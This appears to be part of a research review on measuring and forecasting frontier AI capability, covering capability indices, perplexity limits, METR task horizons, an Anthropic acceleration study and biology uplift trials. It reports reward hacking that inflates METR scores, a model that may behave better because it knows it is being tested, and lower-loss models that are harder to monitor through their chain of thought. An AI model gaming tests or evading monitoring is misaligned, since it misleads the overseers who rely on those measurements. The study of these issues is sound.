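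The larger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write tests that separate the current frontier models, and since 2024 many of these tests have concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the newest models' strongest areas. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The index also began to rise faster in 2024. Lewis suspects that the change in tests explains part of this, but calls the evidence far from conclusive because it is also consistent with a real acceleration. The formula can distinguish improvements in models from changes in tests only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which is doubtful.

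Stricter statistics would not remove the difficulty. If every benchmark had the same slope, each extra unit on the scale would multiply a model's odds of success on any task by the same factor, so a unit would have a fixed meaning. But the scale would measure how well models answer test questions, which could still relate to useful or dangerous ability in almost any way. For example, a small gain in reliability may matter a great deal to a pharmacist and very little to an attacker who can retry.

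Lewis applies the same argument to the task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The research organisation METR measured a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every minute were an equal amount of capability, that update would have added more than all earlier progress in AI. The same increase is about 1.3 when counted in doublings.

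According to Lewis, Epoch replies that capability, or at least "impressiveness", rises in a straight line with the index, even if other things people care about may not. That is hard to reconcile with the index's own finding that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that limited data on the older models might explain the mismatch, or that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller.

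A better defence is that the index predicts results that were not used to build it. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of METR's task horizons, it explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. An index can be useful for prediction whatever its units mean. Forecasters can also avoid much of the objection by predicting something concrete, such as a score on a particular test by a particular date.

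thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR report which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. The finding rests partly on the capabilities index, so "twice as fast" means twice as many index points per year.

### Too few models with the right measurements

Like an index, any attempt to explain capability by its causes needs overlapping data. Costa tried to forecast capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but found too little public data to do so. Of 62 selected models, only seven had both a compute estimate and a METR task horizon. All 35 open-weight models had compute estimates but no METR result. Of the 27 closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. A forecaster who fits a line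 through the seven remaining models is relying mostly on older, closed systems and cannot tell whether compute or better methods made the later ones stronger.

Costa also found that 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR. An error in METR's tasks or methods would affect most of the evidence. But the percentage depends heavily on what Costa chose to collect. The audit covers METR's horizons at two success rates for 26 models, which would account for all 52 results. A collection like Ho and colleagues', with 38 benchmarks, would look less concentrated. This concern still applies to forecasts that rely on task horizons, because METR is the main source of task-horizon data.

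Replacing a test with a new version can also distort measurements of progress. Seven models were tested on both the old and new versions of METR's test, and a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Joining the two series without a correction would make progress look faster from the date of the switch. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, even the direction of the correction is unclear. Differences between models are about the same size on both tests on a logistic scale, but about 30% larger on MMLU-Pro in percentage points. Six shared models are too few to tell which scale is right. Costa calculates that it would take 23 to 31 shared models to reliably detect a new version stretching the differences between models by 10%, so testers who replace a benchmark should run a few dozen older models on the new version too.

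### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

A measure taken before a model sees any benchmark would avoid many of these problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. It applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Testers give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

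L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. Perplexity itself is eᴸ. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki reported losses on OpenAI's internal computer code and described what models could do at each level. The probabilities in the table follow from the losses, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms as is usual:

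| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Loss has kept falling while one benchmark after another saturated, and Pachocki expects loss to stay informative. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to today's monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

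The table also shows a weakness of the proposal, because the abilities on the right were only observed afterwards. thezvi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi adds that the correlation with mathematical ability may partly reflect everything about the models improving at once. A limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where danger begins, though it could be relaxed later if it turned out too strict.

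Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers make arbitrary choices. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.40, the same fall would remove only 22%. Small changes in loss near the minimum could therefore accompany large gains in intelligence.

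Comparing loss across companies is also difficult because they use different test texts and divide them into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. The loss per token is 1.0 if one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, but 1.25 if another's splits it into 200. thezvi is concerned that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes would solve the token problem, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has suggested a measure like this. Microsoft could already report a loss comparable to OpenAI's, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it had access to OpenAI's test text and splits text the same way. Other companies would need a shared test text that was not in any model's training data.

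### Anthropic's reply

The most serious weakness, which Pachocki also lists, is that loss ignores everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures:

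| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses for the Claude models look much lower only because Anthropic uses different test data and units. Within each company, models with nearly the same loss differ by 10 to 22 index points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

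Anthropic calculated the index scores itself, and it has a stake in the argument. But Ho and colleagues had estimated scores for the four OpenAI models a year earlier, at 1.77, 2.28, 2.51 and 2.09, which put the models in the same order. The gaps between models also match, with one unit on their scale equal to about 30 of Anthropic's points. This agreement supports Kaplan's ranking, but it does not answer Lewis, because both scales come from the same kind of formula.

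According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan holds that a model's loss tends to set a lower limit on its capabilities but no upper limit. A low loss is therefore a warning sign, but a high loss doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. 机器之心 reports that developers could make their models' loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower an index score, they would have to make the product worse or lie about it. Companies could also comply honestly by training smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this approach more dangerous because badly designed rewards can encourage reward hacking.

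As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. In automated audits of bad behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5, which has the smallest pretrained base, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed. However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. The dispute about loss limits depends largely on whether that expectation is right.

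### Why training compute predicts less than expected

Compute is easier to define than loss and harder to disguise, so some laws use it to decide which models need extra scrutiny. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outsiders had generally assumed they used more. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more.

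Kaplan's explanation is that better methods have contributed more than bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. On their scale, using ten times as much compute with the same methods adds about 0.39 units, while a year of improvement in methods adds about 0.3 units with the same compute. The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, for which the estimates ranged from about fourfold to twentyfold.

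Companies also use compute outside the final training run, for experiments and for generating training data. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company's total computing power may therefore be a better predictor of how fast its models will improve than the size of any single run.

### Using several measures together

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of capability after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already begun publishing figures of the last kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research done by AI, how AI agents are overseen, and how computing power is divided.

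A combined measure still depends on how well testers elicit each model's capabilities. Anthropic's index puts Fable 5.2 at 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, although the two tie on Epoch's public index. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one, which may explain the gap. Outsiders also cannot test models that companies have not released. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, nearly seven points more than Fable 5.2, so an index of public models was already behind the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let in independent evaluators, who could test such models directly.

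The companies would still need a rule for when the measures conflict. If they averaged the measures, a good result on one could hide a dangerous result on another. If any single measure could trigger a pause, the rule would catch both a model like GPT-4.5, with low loss, and a model like o3, with high capability after training. It would also cause more false alarms, increasingly so as measures were added.

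## Extrapolating trends in capability

An index score shows how capable a model is today, but an assessment that has to hold for a year also depends on how fast models improve. The best-known series for extrapolating is METR's task horizon, which begins with models from 2019 and measures capability in human working time, a unit that is easy to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear.

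### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original tasks ranged from single steps that take a programmer a second to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these times probably overestimate how long the work would take people who already know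 the project, because the hired professionals start each task without that knowledge.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. The curve resembles the one behind the capability index, except that task difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the models' scores.

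METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's figures for the best public models of early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 6 hours | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |
| 48 hours | 28% |

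If the same curve held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be about 44 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% figure because estimating one would require many more tasks of that length, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with that horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who keeps retrying would therefore gain mostly on the mixed third. The chance of eventual success would rise towards two thirds, rather than towards certainty, as it would if every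 attempt were independent.

The last step is to plot the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means exponential growth:

horizon after T months = horizon now × 2^(T/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. METR compared this with a straight line on an ordinary scale and with a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date, and found that the exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better. It did not use an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of such a curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

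### How the 2026 revision changed the doubling time

The first estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated:

| Models released | Original doubling time | Revised doubling time | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
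| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17-fold |

The first row stayed the same partly because METR did not retest any model from before 2023 and kept the old values for the earliest ones. In the later rows, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the faster progress comes from the choice of tasks.

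The starting date matters even more than the revision. Extrapolating from data since 2019 gives less than fourfold growth in the horizon over a year, while using only data since 2024 gives 17-fold growth. The later start excludes models built by older methods, but it leaves so few points that one unusual model can change the slope. The doubling time since 2023 is a reasonable compromise, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, although METR cautions that the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks.

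### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. The revised collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the other 26.

Estimates of time horizons have very wide margins of error. Metavert gives an interval of 5 to 61 hours for the public frontier of about 12 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached. At a four-month doubling time, going from the lower end of that interval to the upper end would take more than 14 months. METR had first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

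The trend is less uncertain than these intervals suggest, because an unusually easy set of long tasks would raise the horizons of all the strongest models together. But this is little help in judging whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

Reward hacking can also make a model's time horizon look longer than it is. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR rescores the runs it catches, but any it misses still count as successes.

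METR's log of new measurements stopped in May for some time, with no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, since it lacks the staff to test them all. Longer tasks would help only temporarily. If time horizons double every four months, another year of measurement would require tasks eight times as long. Tasks would grow from 16 hours to 128, more than three working weeks, and several experts would have to be paid to attempt each one.

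### A trend in cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks their performance on cybersecurity tasks, which are more closely tied to a specific harm than general software work is. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. It also found that models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

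This trend is directly relevant to the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, but it captures only some of the factors involved. An attacker also has to choose a target, avoid detection and turn access into money or damage, and defenders can respond in ways that test tasks usually don't include. The estimate is also a year old. METR's software trend turned out steeper when METR added tasks and gave more weight to recent models, so the eight-month figure may no longer hold in late 2026.

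### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose an assessor concludes that today's models are safe for some use and would remain so until their task horizon had grown by a factor of k. The formula for exponential growth can be turned round to give the longest forecast period that this margin supports:

forecast period = d × log₂(k)

| Doubling time | Growth over 18 months | Time until twofold growth | Until fourfold | Until tenfold |
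|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.8-fold | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 5.9-fold | 7 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 23-fold | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 64-fold | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |

Doubling times of seven months and four months are both defensible readings of METR's data. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours, the slower rate leads to a horizon of about 71 hours after 18 months and the faster one to about 271 hours, nearly four times as long.

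The time a safety margin lasts grows only with the logarithm of the margin. At a four-month doubling time, a tenfold margin lasts only about five months longer than a fourfold one. Underestimating the current horizon also shortens that time. If the true horizon is already twice the estimate, a fourfold margin lasts four months instead of eight. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about five times the central estimate, so the true horizon could already exceed a fourfold margin before the forecast period begins.

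Assessors also have to decide whether a forecast covers companies' internal models or only public ones. METR judged in early 2026 that internal models probably had time horizons of 16 hours or more, when the best public models were at 12 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that lead equals at least 1.7 months of progress, so a forecast based on public models would be late by at least that much for internal ones. The lead matters for assessing risks inside the companies and for anticipating what they will release next.

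A 23-fold longer horizon does not mean 23 times the risk. On the curve above, a model with a 12-hour horizon has about a 31% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 40 hours. After 18 months, that chance would be about 60% at the slower rate of progress and 78% at the faster one, if the slope of the curve stays the same. The choice between doubling times matters much less for this task than the growth factors for the horizon suggest. It matters more for tasks that are far out of reach today, including many that worry safety researchers.

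### Evidence that the rate itself changed

All these calculations assume a constant doubling time. If a forecaster expects a doubling time of seven months, but it halves midway through an 18-month period, the horizon grows more than 14-fold instead of sixfold.

AI capabilities seem to have started improving faster in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also looked for a break in four measures and found an acceleration in three, around the time reasoning models, which write out chains of thought, appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which used WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

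WeirdML may be the exception because progress sped up mainly on the kinds of task that companies were training for. Epoch AI suggests this explanation, since recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have detected only a large change. The three measures that agree are also weaker evidence than three independent ones, because many of the same models determine all of them. Lewis's suspicion that newer benchmarks exaggerate recent progress applies here too. Even so, a forecaster who had extrapolated the older trend through 2025 would have underestimated progress on most measures.

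### METR's study inside Anthropic

Public models may not reflect the latest change in the speed of progress. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic with data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that progress at the company was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times plausible.

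The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Both results make the finding look less secure. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

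For a forecast about the whole industry, a speedup of 1.4 times is the better starting point. If growth in the task horizon speeds up as much as growth in the index, a doubling time of four months falls to 2.9 months at 1.4 times the old rate and 2.1 months at 1.9 times. A fourfold margin then lasts about six months or four months, respectively, instead of eight.

Outsiders could easily have missed the change. thezvi notes that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That explanation becomes hard to defend only when the unreleased models are included.

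METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, employees estimated their own speedup at up to 12 times, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

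The cause matters for extrapolation because a speedup that comes from AI can feed on itself. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is less than half the increase from doubling both. By this reasoning, AI's share falls below 50%. The two accounts are partly compatible, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, not in the compute used for experiments. But they imply different forecasts. If Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage or a law limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure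 suggests.

Readers cannot settle the question, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster too. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves the public estimate of 1.9 much better supported than the 80%.

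METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This result depends mostly on the assumption of compounding. About a year of faster progress is enough to estimate a new rate roughly, but not to show that the rate will keep rising. An assessor can allow for this possibility by shortening the forecast period, without treating the date as a prediction.

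### Slow adoption as an objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a perfect forecast of capability could be a poor forecast of impact. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which is limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions change. They expect the economic effects to take decades and adoption to be particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous.

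METR's own findings support part of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is similarly cautious about its study of Anthropic, where the speedup may not extend to messy work.

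One reply is that adoption is no longer slow. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. People rarely pay for tools they do not use, so this is good evidence that uptake is rapid, but weaker evidence that it is speeding up. Combined growth can rise because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two hypothetical companies with revenues of 10 and 1 grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

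Revenue is also a poor measure of how deeply a hospital or a bank has changed its work. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI into what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore stands for job losses and medical accidents. These harms depend on how often people rely on a model, which a capability trend does not measure.

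The objection is much weaker for misuse. A criminal group does not need a procurement process, staff training or a regulator's approval, and a few early adopters may be enough to do serious damage. The objection is also weak for AI research, where the people who build the models are the first to use them. METR's study suggests that adoption there is already fast enough to change the trend.

Slow adoption can even raise the risk, because defenders adopt new tools slowly too. If a hospital takes a year to introduce a new security tool, and capabilities double every four months, the attackers' models will have gone through three doublings by the time the tool is in place.

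## Experiments on what people can do with AI help

An uplift trial measures how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do, which benchmark scores do not show. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the best alternative, usually the ordinary internet.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, and assigning people by chance tends to even out such differences. The choice of comparison group matters as much. If that group had no internet access, a chatbot would look dangerous just for repeating what is on Wikipedia. The outcome measured should also be something an attacker would have to achieve, such as a finished piece of laboratory work.

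A trial comes closer to measuring risk than a benchmark does because it estimates how likely people are to succeed with and without AI when they have to think of their own questions and judge the answers. It doesn't measure how many attempts people would make or how much harm each success would cause. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build weapons, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills, and nobody knows exactly how well success at these tasks predicts success at building a weapon.

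Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If nobody succeeds without AI but some people succeed with it, U is infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. The ratio alone can mislead. A rise from 1% to 3% and one from 30% to 90% both triple the success rate, but over 100 attempts the first adds two successes and the second adds 60. They also recommend testing the AI by itself, to see whether the person contributes anything.

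Companies often start with cheaper tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a developer can usually judge a model safe if it scores below one already judged safe. Comparing simulated attacks with and without AI becomes more useful once experts can no longer name a necessary step that the model would fail to help with.

### Novices in a laboratory

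*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of the participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

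The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pools all five tasks gives an uplift of 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate calls for some caution because the researchers turned to the analysis after completion rates proved so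 low, but it uses far more of the data than the main outcome and is the better estimate.

### Novices at a computer

Uplift was much larger on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from midway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it.

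Accuracy rose about three and a half times with AI help. The paper says "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%.

The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a scientific background did all the question-and-answer benchmarks, and they alternated between the two conditions by a fixed rule instead of at random. A few of them also came across some of the questions online. These flaws could have distorted the size of the effect but are unlikely to have produced all of it.

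On one benchmark, a long virology problem, novices scored lower with AI (53.4%) than without it (58.2%), though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that AI didn't help because they had given all participants the key scientific paper. If so, much of the uplift on other benchmarks came from finding the right source, and someone who already has it would gain less. An error in this benchmark's instructions makes the explanation less certain.

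### Why hands-on uplift was smaller

Both studies used mid-2025 models from the same three companies, so the models do not explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the studies' intervals barely overlap. For a starting accuracy of 5%, the computer study's interval corresponds to a gain of 2.4 to 5.3 times, while the laboratory study's interval is 0.74 to 2.62 times.

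In tasks done at a computer, a model can supply the finished answer and the person only has to pass it on, but many people did this badly. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices who could consult leading models scored 25.3%.

In a laboratory, the person has to carry out the model's advice. Some of the skill this takes, such as seeing whether cells are healthy, is hard to put into text, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In the task of choosing genetic material, the models often recommended the wrong items. AI users submitted their first requests sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right items.

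### Trials run by AI companies

The companies' own trials mostly concern planning and research, so they resemble the computer study more than the laboratory one. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the published results up to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025:

| Company and task | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, plans for acquiring bioweapons (Claude 3.7 Sonnet report) | Not published | 2.1, significant |
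| Anthropic, the same kind of plan (Claude 4 report) | Not published | Opus 4: 2.5, significant; Sonnet 4: 1.7 and Sonnet 3.7: 1.5, neither significant |
| Anthropic, reconstructing a virus (Opus 4.5 report) | Not published | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |
| Anthropic, acquiring an infectious virus | 24, in groups of 8 | Not published, not significant |
| OpenAI, research on biological threats | 100, in groups of 25 | 1.15, not significant |
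| Meta, a cybersecurity challenge | 62 | Not published, not significant |

Within each trial, newer and larger Claude models gave more uplift, as one would expect from benchmarks. But the uplift ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was apparently 2.1 in one planning trial and 1.5 in the next. That difference is larger than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 within the second trial, so comparing ratios from different trials is a poor way to track progress. Vaccaro and colleagues also object to the small samples and missing comparison groups. Without sample sizes or confidence intervals, outsiders cannot tell whether ratios of 2.5 and 1.7 differ by more than chance.

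Anthropic still acted on the figures. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift in the company's trials contributed to the stricter safety level it gave Claude Opus 4.

### What a null result can rule out

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that AI made little difference or that the trial was too small to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters also expected far more people to succeed than did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to about 12% of the AI group succeeding. It would have needed roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

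Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them, for example fivefold, and to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the study finds no significant effect, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude an uplift of that size. By this standard, the laboratory trial is good evidence against fivefold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a doubling. Fivefold looks too lax as a general limit because, other things being equal, even doubling the success rate doubles the expected harm.

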